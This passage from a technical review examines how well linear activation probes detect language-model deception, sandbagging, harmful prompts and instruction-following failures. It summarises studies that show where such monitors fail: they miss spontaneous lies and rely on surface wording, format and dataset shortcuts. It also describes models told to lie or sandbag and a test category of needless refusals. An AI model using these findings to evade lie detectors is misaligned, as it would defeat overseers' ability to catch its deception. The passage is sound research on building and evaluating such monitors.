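The sandbagging scores give some reason to suspect such a shortcut. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples in every model, including the smallest, with 1B parameters. By contrast, the scores of probes trained and tested on roleplaying rose with size within the Llama family, from 0.863 at 1B to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. The near-perfect sandbagging score in the smallest model may mean that a simple feature of the answers is enough to predict the label.

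The 70B model also generated all the replies, including the lies, and the smaller models only processed the text. Deliberately choosing a wrong answer requires some representation of the right one, which a 1B model reading the reply may not have. The labels therefore describe the 70B model's behaviour, but the probe has to detect that behaviour from whatever trace the text leaves in a smaller model's activations.

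The result of a given transfer can vary widely even when the language model is the same. Yoo and Skapars also trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using data from the same source, and got 0.606, while the independent test got 0.157. Yoo and Skapars had dropped ambiguous roleplaying replies, leaving 231, while the other test used 287. It is unclear whether this explains the gap, but the result must depend on more than which two behaviours are used. Small datasets also add noise. Before switching to cross-validation, the independent researcher tried single train-test splits of the roleplaying data, with only about 17 honest dialogues in each validation set, and the held-out AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed.

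Tests on a broader collection of lies gave similar results. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) assembled *Liars' Bench*, a set of lies and honest replies that varies both the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. The detectors they tested systematically missed certain types of lie, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. A white-box probe should have its greatest advantage on these lies, because the text provides little help.

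### Harmful requests and surface patterns

The experiments on harmful requests in *False Sense of Security* tested more directly for shortcuts. The probes were support vector machines, another type of linear classifier in their standard form, and took as input the model's last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers trained them to separate a set of malicious prompts from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset, then tested them on malicious prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless instructions from Dolly.

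The paper measures accuracy, which depends on a threshold. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so an accuracy of 29.5% means that the probe flagged 29.5% of them. The Dolly results make a badly placed threshold unlikely as a general explanation, although it could cause such a low accuracy even if the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. When ForbiddenQuestions supplied the malicious training prompts, probes on six of the seven language models flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts (10.2% and 0% for Gemma-3-27b). Lowering the threshold would flag more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

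Grammar may be partly responsible. The malicious training prompts were largely questions, while Alpaca consists of instructions, so a probe could learn to treat questions as malicious and instructions as benign. That rule would help in training, where nothing would penalise it, but would fail on harmful requests worded as instructions.

Three further experiments tested how far surface patterns could explain the results. In the simplest, the researchers replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. The probes' accuracy of over 98% on those datasets is therefore no evidence that they detected anything deeper than surface patterns, though this doesn't prove that they used the same words as the classifier.

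Next, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original malicious prompts flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to remove wording typical of the malicious prompts, and the probes correctly classified 83–100% of the paraphrases as harmless. Since the content was harmless both times, the change in wording must have caused most of the improvement, though paraphrasing may also have made the prompts more like the ordinary instructions in the training set.

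Finally, the probes were wrong on 40–80% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

*False Sense of Security* concludes that the probes learned instructional patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness. This is well supported for these probes, but it doesn't follow that the language models lack a representation of harm, because the training sets did little to discourage the shortcut. The harmless examples came from general instruction collections, and few would have resembled "How to make a bread". Including such prompts as hard negatives would have penalised the shortcut. Training data can therefore lack coverage of the harmless class as well as the harmful one.

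### Lies told on instruction and lies told without it

Most of the deception in these tests was prompted by the setup, such as an instruction to deceive, a role with a motive to lie or a trained-in trigger. A deployed monitor would also have to catch unprompted lies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared prompted and unprompted lies directly. They mainly studied a training method in which a probe chooses which replies get a more expensive review, so they needed to know which lies the probe would miss.

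Their data came from DolusChat, a collection of scenarios in which the system prompt contains some ordinary facts and one that the assistant might have a reason to hide. In one scenario, new irrigation equipment has raised a farm's efficiency by 10%. The truthful reply gives this figure, and the deceptive one claims almost 50%. The researchers used a static set of replies written by people and other language models, and an on-policy set that Llama models generated themselves, often with an added instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified each reply as truthful, deceptive or ambiguous.

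Some replies were deceptive even though the model wasn't instructed to deceive. In the held-out test data, these spontaneous lies made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies (9%) for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 (4%) for the 70B model. The paper's description of how the replies were generated gives a share of 27–29% and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two types using a paired AUROC, the probability that a deceptive reply scores above the truthful reply to the same prompt. Pairing the replies prevents differences between scenarios from affecting the comparison.

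| Model | Training replies | Spontaneous lies, paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | On-policy | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Static | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | On-policy | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Static | 0.53 |

On instructed lies, the same probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00. With 122 pairs, chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the score of 0.53 is indistinguishable from guessing, while 0.72 is well above it. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies by the 8B model and 2% by the 70B model.

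The overall AUROC gave almost no hint of this. It was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. An ordinary AUROC is an average over the kinds of positive example, weighted by how common each is. If a probe ranked 96% of the lies perfectly and scored 0.53 on the remaining 4%, its overall AUROC would be

$$0.96 \times 1.00 + 0.04 \times 0.53 \approx 0.98.$$

A developer who looked only at the total could conclude that the probe was nearly perfect.

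### Too few examples, or different examples?

The gap may exist because the training data contained few spontaneous lies. The static replies included none of the monitored model's own spontaneous lies. If the on-policy training sets had the same proportion of spontaneous lies as the test data, they contained at most about 240 for the 8B model and 125 for the 70B model, along with many more instructed lies. For both models, the on-policy probes detected spontaneous lies better than the static probes did, as one would expect if even a few examples help. But the on-policy training replies also matched the test replies in style and length, which could have produced the same improvement.

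Labelling errors are another possible reason. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 10% of honest replies deceptive and correctly identifies 90% of lies. If the model is told to deceive and 90 of its 100 replies are lies, the judge labels 81 lies and one honest reply as deceptive. If the model is not told to deceive and only 10 of its 100 replies are lies, the judge labels nine lies and nine honest replies as deceptive. About 1% of the replies labelled deceptive are honest in the first case, and 50% in the second. A perfect lie detector would then score only 0.75 on the replies labelled as spontaneous lies, because it could do no better than guess on the half that are honest.

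These percentages are hypothetical, but some of the published examples fit the explanation. In one, a logistics system has let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts. The replies labelled truthful and deceptive both disclose this in nearly the same words, and the probe scores each 0.09. In another, a refugee shelter has received 60% of its promised food. The reply labelled truthful says so, and the one labelled deceptive says that 40% was missing. The reply labelled deceptive also claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments, which may be a lie or an invented detail.

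However, label errors can't explain the whole gap. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the spontaneous lies were really honest replies, and a detector could only guess on those, its paired AUROC would be at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$. The on-policy probe for the 70B model scored 0.72, so under this assumption at most 56% of the lie labels can be wrong. The static probe scored 0.53 on the same replies, so it missed a signal that the on-policy probe used. That signal was present in the activations, though it might be a feature of style that the judge associated with deception.

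The model's awareness that it is deceiving may differ too. A model told to deceive has some representation of that goal while it writes. Without the instruction, a false statement might reflect a deliberate omission or just a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that smaller models often invent content absent from the prompt. Their judge considered only whether a reply attempted to mislead, given the facts in the prompt, and had no access to what the model believed. Ying and colleagues check for sycophantic lies by first asking the model the same question without pressure, and a similar check would remove some of these mistakes.

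Instructed lies may also be easy to detect for reasons that have little to do with intent. A blunt denial of the sensitive fact is a more likely common feature than the stage directions in several of the published examples, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice. A probe could detect many lies from those stage directions, but the static probe also recognised instructed lies, and the published static examples contain no stage directions. Reliance on blunt denial would also explain why both probes struggle with spontaneous replies that mention the fact but mislead by euphemism or emphasis.

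Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. The misses still matter to a developer, since human reviewers are also likely to miss subtle lies, but the subtlety does change the remedy. If the problem is a lack of spontaneous examples, adding more would help, but if their labels are unreliable, adding more could teach the probe the judge's mistakes. Training a probe only on spontaneous lies, with labels checked by people, would measure how well a probe can detect them at best and help show whether scarcity or labelling is the problem.

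### Sources of disagreement between the tests

Model size probably explains some of the difference between the strong and weak results. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that false alarms tended to decrease with model size when training and test data came from the same source. In the tests of malicious prompts, however, probes did not consistently transfer better on larger models. A probe trained partly on BeaverTailsEval, another set of malicious prompts, flagged 29% of HarmBench prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 13% on the 70B version.

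The evidence on high-stakes conversations also suggests that model size has a limited effect. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755 on a set of real conversations, compared with about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' 70B probe. Bajwa and Poesio again suggest scale as a possible reason, but they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' comparison across sizes, in which the same type of probe scored 0.887 at 8B and 0.916 at 70B. That difference of 0.03 leaves most of the 0.2 gap unexplained. Bajwa and Poesio's 8B experiment also used a subsample of the training data and left out the tokens that mark the structure of a chat, either of which could have contributed to the gap.

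Similarity of format predicts the results rather better. When Bajwa and Poesio moved their sycophancy probes from topics such as geography and translation to arithmetic, they kept the template in which a professor states a belief and the assistant agrees or disagrees. The best score fell only from 0.976 to 0.879. The high-stakes probes moved from short synthetic requests to real multi-turn conversations, and the scores of all five fell by 0.20 to 0.28. The sycophancy probes may still be detecting agreement in general, since Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether they could distinguish flattery from honest agreement.

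It matters for the same reason whether the monitored model wrote the training replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on static DolusChat replies and applied it to replies by the 8B model. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies. The scenarios were of the same type, so changing who wrote the replies was enough to make the detector impractical.

Whether a detector appears to transfer well can depend on the measure used. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, a dataset in which a system prompt pressures the assistant to lie, and applied them to DolusChat. When the threshold was set to catch at least 90% of lies, the model trained with this detector ended up with nearly as little undetected deception as one trained with a DolusChat detector. But for Qwen models, the MASK detector flagged over 30% of truthful replies when it caught 90%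 of lies, while a DolusChat detector flagged under 3% for models above a billion parameters.

The kinds of lies in the training set also affected the false-positive rate. One subset of MASK included cases where the assistant denies facts given in its prompt, which is what happens in many DolusChat lies. Another replaced these with cases where the assistant repeats a falsehood after a challenge. Detectors trained on the second subset had consistently lower AUROCs and much higher false-positive rates. This suggests that coverage matters, but the second subset was also smaller, with 628 examples against 784.

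A small change to the input can also improve transfer. Before applying the probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues added an exchange in which the user asks whether the reply was truthful and the assistant answers "Yes". For Llama models, this greatly improved transfer from a set of 612 simple true and false statements to DolusChat. The added exchange had no effect when the probe was trained on DolusChat, and it made detection somewhat worse for Qwen models. Each comparison used the same training examples, so part of the transfer gap depended on where the probe read the activations.

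### Why a transfer gap does not identify its cause

A transfer test usually changes the kind of behaviour together with several other properties of the data. The main deception results illustrate the problem.

| Transfer | Model | AUROC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs to AI Liar | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 (best probe) | Scenario and length of the prompt |
| Instruction pairs to roleplaying | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.706 (best probe) | Scenario, length and wording of the two replies |
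| Roleplaying to sandbagging | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 or 0.606 | Answer format and type of task |
| Yes/no answers to sleeper-agent prompts | Claude 2 class | 0.993 | Topic, format and position in the conversation |
| Static replies to spontaneous lies | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.53 (paired) | Author, style and explicitness of the lie |

A low score in such a test is useful to a developer because it shows where the probe will fail, even if the cause is unknown. It does not prove that the training set lacked the right kind of deception. The roleplaying probe might have failed on sandbagging because the two behaviours involve different representations, or because its training data included no multiple-choice answers. A high score is similarly ambiguous, since the probe may have transferred because the two datasets share a format.

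A high ceiling isn't conclusive, because it may itself rest on a shortcut. For sandbagging in the small models, a difference in format could explain the high ceiling and the reversed transfer, but so could a real difference in how the models represent the two behaviours.

Varying the format and the kind of deception separately would help to show which one makes a probe fail. A developer could train a probe on roleplaying lies in free-form dialogue, then test it on roleplaying lies in multiple-choice form and on sandbagging in free-form dialogue. If the probe failed only on the multiple-choice lies, the format would be the likely cause, whereas failure only on the sandbagging would point to the kind of deception.

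Even then, a failure on a new kind of behaviour would not show that adding examples of it to the training set would help. To test this, the developer has to train two probes on the same language model, with the same amount of data and the same harmless examples, and include the new kind in only one training set. The difference between the two probes' scores on that kind measures how much its examples contribute.

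## Controlled experiments that remove one kind of example at a time

Checkervarty removed a single kind of example from a set of training conversations and measured how much less a probe then learned about that kind. The study did this for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

For all three concepts, the probe needed a similarly small number of examples of each kind to learn it, making half of its eventual improvement within about 7 to 17 examples. The concepts differed much more in how much examples of one kind helped the probe detect the others. Examples of the other kinds supplied nearly everything the probe needed for high-stakes situations, and between half and two thirds of it for instruction following.

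### Fourteen test sets

Each concept has its own test sets, and each test set counts as one kind of example. The sets contain 6,462 conversations in total. The four high-stakes sets come from McKenzie and colleagues and consist of chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues and tool calls. The four sets of harmful replies cover decisions made by an AI in an institutional role, advice on personal dilemmas, answers to dangerous requests, and everyday chat.

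The six instruction-following sets each represent one way of failing.

| Kind | What the user provides | The reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | A harmless question | Declines to answer |
| Biased substitution | A preference for a stereotyped answer, and a request for an objective one | Gives the stereotyped answer |
| Embellishment | A question about a text | Answers from a morally exaggerated rewrite |
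| Contradiction | A health document, and an instruction to rely on it or to assume it is wrong | Gives the opposite of what the instruction requires |
| Drift between documents | A second document in a later turn | Keeps the answer based on the first |
| Drift in dialogue | A new question in a later turn | Paraphrases the answer to the old one |

As in most of the harmful-reply sets, every failing reply is paired with one that responds to the same user messages and follows their instructions. Checkervarty kept a pair only if two language models agreed with both labels, and people checked 30–40% of the harmful-reply and instruction-following samples.

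Most of the probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. They give each token a linear score, then average the scores, weighting higher ones more. Since the ceilings are all close to 1, low detection scores suggest that the training data is the cause.

### A general description leaves instruction probes at 0.71

Four language models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B) wrote the synthetic training conversations. In one condition, Checkervarty gave them a general prompt with a definition of the concept and one example. In the other, a detailed prompt also described the kinds of example in the test sets and asked for one kind at a time. The probes trained on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws for most training set sizes.

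With 590 samples from the general prompt, the instruction probes had a mean AUROC of only 0.71. More data did not reliably improve the score. With Llama's conversations, it fell from 0.78 at 80 samples to 0.71 at 590, presumably because the probe became better at detecting the kinds of failure Llama typically writes.

Naming the kinds of example in the prompt raised the score by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. DeepSeek had the best result, rising from 0.79 to 0.93. Nemotron gained only 0.03, so listing a kind in the prompt does not guarantee usable examples of it. The detailed prompt raised scores less on the other concepts, by 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes situations and by at most 0.03 for harmful replies, where the general prompt already gave 0.87 to 0.89.

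Some of the gain for instruction following may come from format. The general prompt asked for two short messages, a request and a reply, while the detailed prompt also allowed conversations with several turns. A two-message conversation can't show a model drifting back to an earlier question, so the general prompt's format alone excluded both kinds of drift.

Both conditions also used target data to decide when to stop training. Training ended when the probe's score peaked on a development set, which came from the same sources as the test sets but shared no conversations with them. A developer with no sample of deployment traffic would have to choose the stopping point some other way, and the resulting probe might score below 0.71.

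Using examples from more generators did not make up for having too few kinds of example. When Checkervarty pooled small general-prompt sets from all four generators, the mean score for high-stakes situations rose from 0.84 to 0.94, but for instruction following the pool did worse than Llama's set alone on four of the six test sets.

### Red-teaming as a source of training data

Checkervarty also automated the search for the probe's mistakes. One language model wrote conversations that the probe might misclassify, a second determined the correct label, and the confirmed mistakes went into the training set with matching examples of the opposite class. The cycle ran ten times from a starting set of 50 samples.

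| Concept | Start | After ten rounds, general description | After ten rounds, kinds listed | Best prompted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| Harmful replies | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.907 |

The search raised the probe's score on instruction following by 0.12 when both models were given the list of kinds, but by only 0.04 when they were given just the concept. Without the list, a model searching for mistakes seems to have missed the same kinds of example as a model writing examples. No search scored higher than the best prompted set for its concept, although the searches used fewer samples. On instruction following, about 250 red-teaming samples did as well as 170 to 350 samples from the detailed prompt.

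### The half-gain size

Comparing how much data different probes need takes a measure that does not depend on how good they eventually become. Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}},$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC after $n$ training samples, $L$ is the level at which the curve starts, $U$ is the level it approaches, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. At $n = m$ the denominator is 2, so the probe has made exactly half of its total gain. That number $m$ is the half-gain size.

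The median half-gain size $m$, the number of samples a probe needs to reach half its gain, was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, compared with 164 for instruction following. If $k = 1$, a probe reaches a fraction $n/(n+m)$ of its gain after $n$ samples. With 80 samples, that is 78% of the gain for $m = 22$ and 33% for $m = 164$.

The raw scores show the same order. Cutting the detailed training sets from 590 samples to 80 lowered scores by at most 0.02 for high-stakes situations, 0.06 for harmful replies and 0.21 for instruction following. By 110 samples, the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B had achieved most of their gain, but the instruction probes had achieved only 40% of theirs on Qwen3-8B and 33% on Mistral-NeMo-12B.

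The choice of concept and test set explained 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of $m$ across 383 curves, while the generator, the prompt and the probed model together explained less than 10%. Within instruction following, however, the generator explained 22–25%, about as much as the test set. A developer monitoring instruction following therefore has good reason to try more than one generator.

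Individual estimates of $m$ are rough, and the medians are more reliable. Each fit estimates four parameters from six or seven sizes, and for a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for $m$ spans more than a factor of ten.

### Removing one kind at a time

The detailed prompt specified one kind of example per batch, and a language model then tagged every generated conversation with its kind. For each test set, Checkervarty trained probes on three selections from the same data: only the matching kind, everything, and everything except the matching kind. Removing a kind removes both its good and bad replies, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the probe was missing.

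Three statistics summarise the results.

The ratio $R$ is the half-gain size of the whole set divided by the half-gain size of the kind's own samples. If the set has $K$ equally common kinds and only the matching kind helps, one sample in $K$ is useful, so the whole set needs $K$ times as many samples and $R = K$. If samples of every kind are equally useful, $R = 1$.

$G$ is the gain from training on the set without the matching kind of example, divided by the gain from training on the whole set. If the whole set raises a probe's score from 0.50 to 1.00 and $G$ is 0.51, the other kinds alone raise it to about 0.76.

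$T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of example and tested on the others. A developer can calculate it within a single generated set, without learning curves.

Checkervarty then repeated the experiment with samples from the development sets. Checkervarty calls these samples real, though some contain model-written text or refusals from a template.

| Concept | Samples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, whole set | R | G | T |
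|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Harmful replies | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| High-stakes situations | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes situations | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

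All entries are medians, so $R$ does not equal the ratio of the two half-gain sizes in its row.

On generated data, the whole-set half-gain size for instruction following was about ten times that of the other two concepts, but its own-kind half-gain size was only 1.6 times theirs. On a logarithmic scale, the factor of 1.6 accounts for 21% of the gap. Checkervarty attributes the remaining 79% to coverage, compared with 66% for real samples.

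The range of 7 to 17 samples is for reaching half of the gain. If $k = 1$, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many samples, or roughly 60 to 150 of each kind. Some kinds also need many more samples than the median. Reaching half of the gain takes 44 samples of the same kind for drift between documents, and 35 for decisions by an AI in an institutional role.

In another experiment in the same paper, the kinds looked less alike. Checkervarty wrote a one-sentence prompt for each of the fourteen test sets and trained a probe on the samples from that prompt alone. The median half-gain size was 38 for instruction following and 20 or less for most of the other test sets. Probes for both kinds of drift were still at chance after 30 samples and still improving at 540. Coverage is probably the larger part of the explanation, but some instruction failures seem harder to learn even in isolation.

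### Which kinds cover which

Coverage is asymmetric between refusals and other instruction failures. A probe trained only on real refusals scored near chance on every other kind of failure, yet training on the other five kinds together produced 85% of the gain on refusals. The templated wording of refusals may explain this. A probe can separate "I can't help with that" from a normal answer without representing whether the reply does what the user asked, which doesn't help it detect replies that contradict a document. The other kinds contain no such phrase, so a probe trained on them has to use a more general feature.

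Training on one kind of example may not cover another kind that fits the same description. In both drift in dialogue and drift between documents, the assistant gives an answer that belongs to an earlier turn. But the generated set without dialogue drift delivered only half of the gain for that kind, even though it still included drift between documents. The whole generated set needed about 32 times as many samples as a set of dialogue drift alone. A factor of six would be expected if the other kinds had no effect, so some of them may have pushed the probe in the wrong direction, although the estimate of 32 is very uncertain. With real samples, the factor was 3.

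Everyday chat is an exception among the harmful replies, because removing its generated examples raised the gain to 3.6 times that of the whole generated set. Its test set is also the only one of the four in which harmful and harmless replies follow different user messages. When a language model rechecked disputed samples from this test set, it rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because the label described the user's request instead of the reply. A probe trained on real samples could reach 0.99 here by judging the request, but generated examples that correctly label the reply would not teach a probe to do that.

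How well a linear probe transfers between kinds of example is hard to predict from the geometry of the class directions. Checkervarty computed the direction between the two classes for each kind and estimated the number of distinct directions for each concept. The estimates were all between 3.4 and 4.0, so the high-stakes kinds looked about as orthogonal as the instruction kinds. But the direction from one high-stakes kind classified generated samples of another with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction following.

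The AUROC formula from the two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. If each kind of example shifts activations by $d$ and the cosine between two kinds' directions is $c$, a probe for one kind separates the other by $dc$, which gives an AUROC of $\Phi(dc/\sqrt{2})$. When the shift is large, the probe can transfer well even if the directions overlap only slightly. With $c = 0.3$, the transfer AUROC is 0.66 for $d = 2$ and 0.96 for $d = 8$.

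Training one probe on many kinds of example also reduced performance only slightly. A probe trained on 300 real samples spread over all six instruction failures had a mean AUROC of 0.969, close to the ceiling of 0.980. In the earlier calculation, a linear probe loses accuracy as it covers more orthogonal kinds, unless the shifts are large.

### Estimating R before building the training set

If other kinds substitute fully, $T$ is 1 and $R$ is 1. If they do not help at all, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ is $K$. Checkervarty draws a straight line between these two points:

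$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

With the real-sample values, this gives

- instruction following: $1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.41 = 5.1$, against a measured 4.7;
- harmful replies: $1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, against 2.5;
- high-stakes situations: $1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.13 = 1.8$, against 1.5.

Multiplying by the own-kind half-gain size gives an estimate of the half-gain size of the whole set. For instruction following, the estimate is 17 × 5.1, or about 87 samples, and the measured size is 75.

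The formula is less accurate for single test sets. It missed by more than a factor of two on two of the fourteen test sets with real samples and five of the thirteen with enough generated samples. A factor of two is a lenient standard, because most measured values lie between 1 and 7. A fixed guess of 2.5 for every test set, chosen with hindsight, would have missed by that much on three of those with real samples and six of those with generated samples. The formula is more useful for ranking concepts, which a fixed guess cannot do.

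It was also weakest for developers with no deployment data, who need it most and have to compute $T$ from generated samples. For instruction following, this gave 3.0, less than half the measured 6.3. Generated examples of different kinds probably share a writing style, which makes transfer between them look easier than it is.

The number of kinds matters as much as $T$ does. *Telling FIBS*, the deception dataset, has 28 families. If transfer between them were 0.75, as it was between the harmful replies, the formula would give $R = 14.5$. But nobody knows whether a straight line fitted to the ends of the range holds for so many kinds, and Checkervarty tested only three concepts, none of them deception. Most of the tests used one linear probe design on one layer of one model. The work also has a single author, and no other group has repeated the removal experiment.

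### Removing one dataset from a large collection

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a larger experiment on malicious prompts, using 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. These included harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in text the model is processing) and harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and test data. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. On the other three main models, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

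Part of this drop may come from using pooled AUROC, which compares scores from separately trained probes. It can fall if one probe gives higher scores overall than another, even when each ranks its own examples well. Accuracies on single datasets avoid this problem but depend on a threshold.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
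| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The effect of leaving out a dataset varies as much here as the effect of leaving out one kind of example did in Checkervarty's tests. When trained without the dataset it was tested on, the probe did almost as well on safeguard but scored 25 points lower on jayavibhav. The enron dataset contains only harmless emails, and leaving it out raised the share the probe wrongly flagged from about 1% to 17%.

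Having a similar dataset in training did not always help. When Fomin left out HarmBench, the probe caught only 43% of HarmBench requests, even though the training data still included AdvBench, another collection of directly harmful requests. When Fomin left out AdvBench instead, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench requests.

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well in training by learning which dataset a prompt came from. A separate linear classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Learning the dataset can't fully explain the gap, though, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two classes more evenly.

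Fomin then tried to remove the shortcut without adding data by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some of the deleted directions also carried information about malice. Six other standard corrections, including reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap either.

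### More datasets or more samples

When data is limited, the usual advice is to add more kinds of example before collecting more of each kind. Checkervarty traces this advice to Kramár and colleagues and to *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether a single hyperplane, the boundary at which a linear probe switches from "false" to "true", could work for many tasks.

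Liu and colleagues first trained a probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat using only TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of answers in eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, excluding the eight test datasets and their tasks. Accuracy on the eight rose to about 70%, and it generally increased with the number of training tasks.

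The number of samples mattered much less. Ten samples per dataset (about 410 in total) gave results comparable to 800 per dataset (nearly 33,000 in total).

That comparison gives little evidence about how many examples of each kind are needed, because all of the test tasks were absent from training. If a task's own examples are missing, collecting 80 times as many examples of other tasks may not help, whether or not the probe has finished learning those other tasks. One would expect this flat result if transfer had reached its limit.

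Liu and colleagues also measured how much adding the missing examples improved accuracy. Logistic regression averaged 69.2% accuracy with no training data from the test task. Adding other datasets for the same task raised this to 71.4%, and adding the test dataset itself raised it to 79.1%. Most of that last gain came from summarisation. On XSum, a set of news summaries, accuracy rose from 64% to 66% and then to 90%, whereas on Natural Questions it rose from 64% to 65% and then to 67%. They used GPT-4 to write false answers for most text-generation datasets, so the XSum probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

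Spreading samples across kinds is the safer choice when transfer is unknown, as long as the developer can name the kinds. Suppose a concept has six kinds with no transfer between them, each with a half-gain size of 17, and $k = 1$. Spreading 100 samples evenly gives about half of the possible gain on every kind. Using all 100 on one kind gives 85% of the possible gain there and none elsewhere, an average of 14%. If the kinds substitute fully, both choices give the same result.

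After that, the number of examples needed of each kind depends on how much the other kinds contribute. For high-stakes situations, about 80 examples in total were nearly enough. For instruction following, Checkervarty recommends planning the number of examples separately for each kind.

Developers sometimes have only a handful of real examples of one kind. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this case with spam emails and with dishonest answers under pressure. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best probe designs, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks, but the benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. On spam text messages, which were absent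 from training, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.01 and lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. They found many near-copies among the generated emails and suspect that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

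## Probes trained for one kind of deception

If a probe trained on one kind of deception detects other kinds poorly, a developer can train a separate probe for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues trained targeted probes for Gemma 2 9B, using examples designed for one of 16 kinds of deception for each probe, and compared them with a general probe on ten datasets.

### Sixteen pairs of instructions

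The kinds come from a taxonomy of human deception in *In the Mind's Eye*, a 1991 book edited by Druckman and Bjork. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an honest prompt and a deceptive prompt for each kind.

| Kind | The honest prompt asks the model to | The deceptive prompt asks the model to |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure | State the truth even when it is unwelcome | Give the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate |
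| Concealment | Be open about the basis for its claims | Hide how it knows things, or leave out context |
| Bluff | Admit uncertainty | Sound certain when it isn't |
| Counterfeit | Cite only sources that exist | Invent sources |

The rest of the instruction-pair recipe stays the same, so the model never conceals or invents anything in the training data. A concealment probe learns how an instruction to conceal changes the model's activations on part of a sentence, such as the first half of a statement about whales.

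The test replies are quite different, because Gemma wrote them itself in longer scenarios, for example as a spokesperson with a reason to deny a fault. Five of the ten datasets come from MASK. The others include the sandbagging data and Convincing Game, in which the model has to persuade the user of something false.

### What the analysis of variance compares

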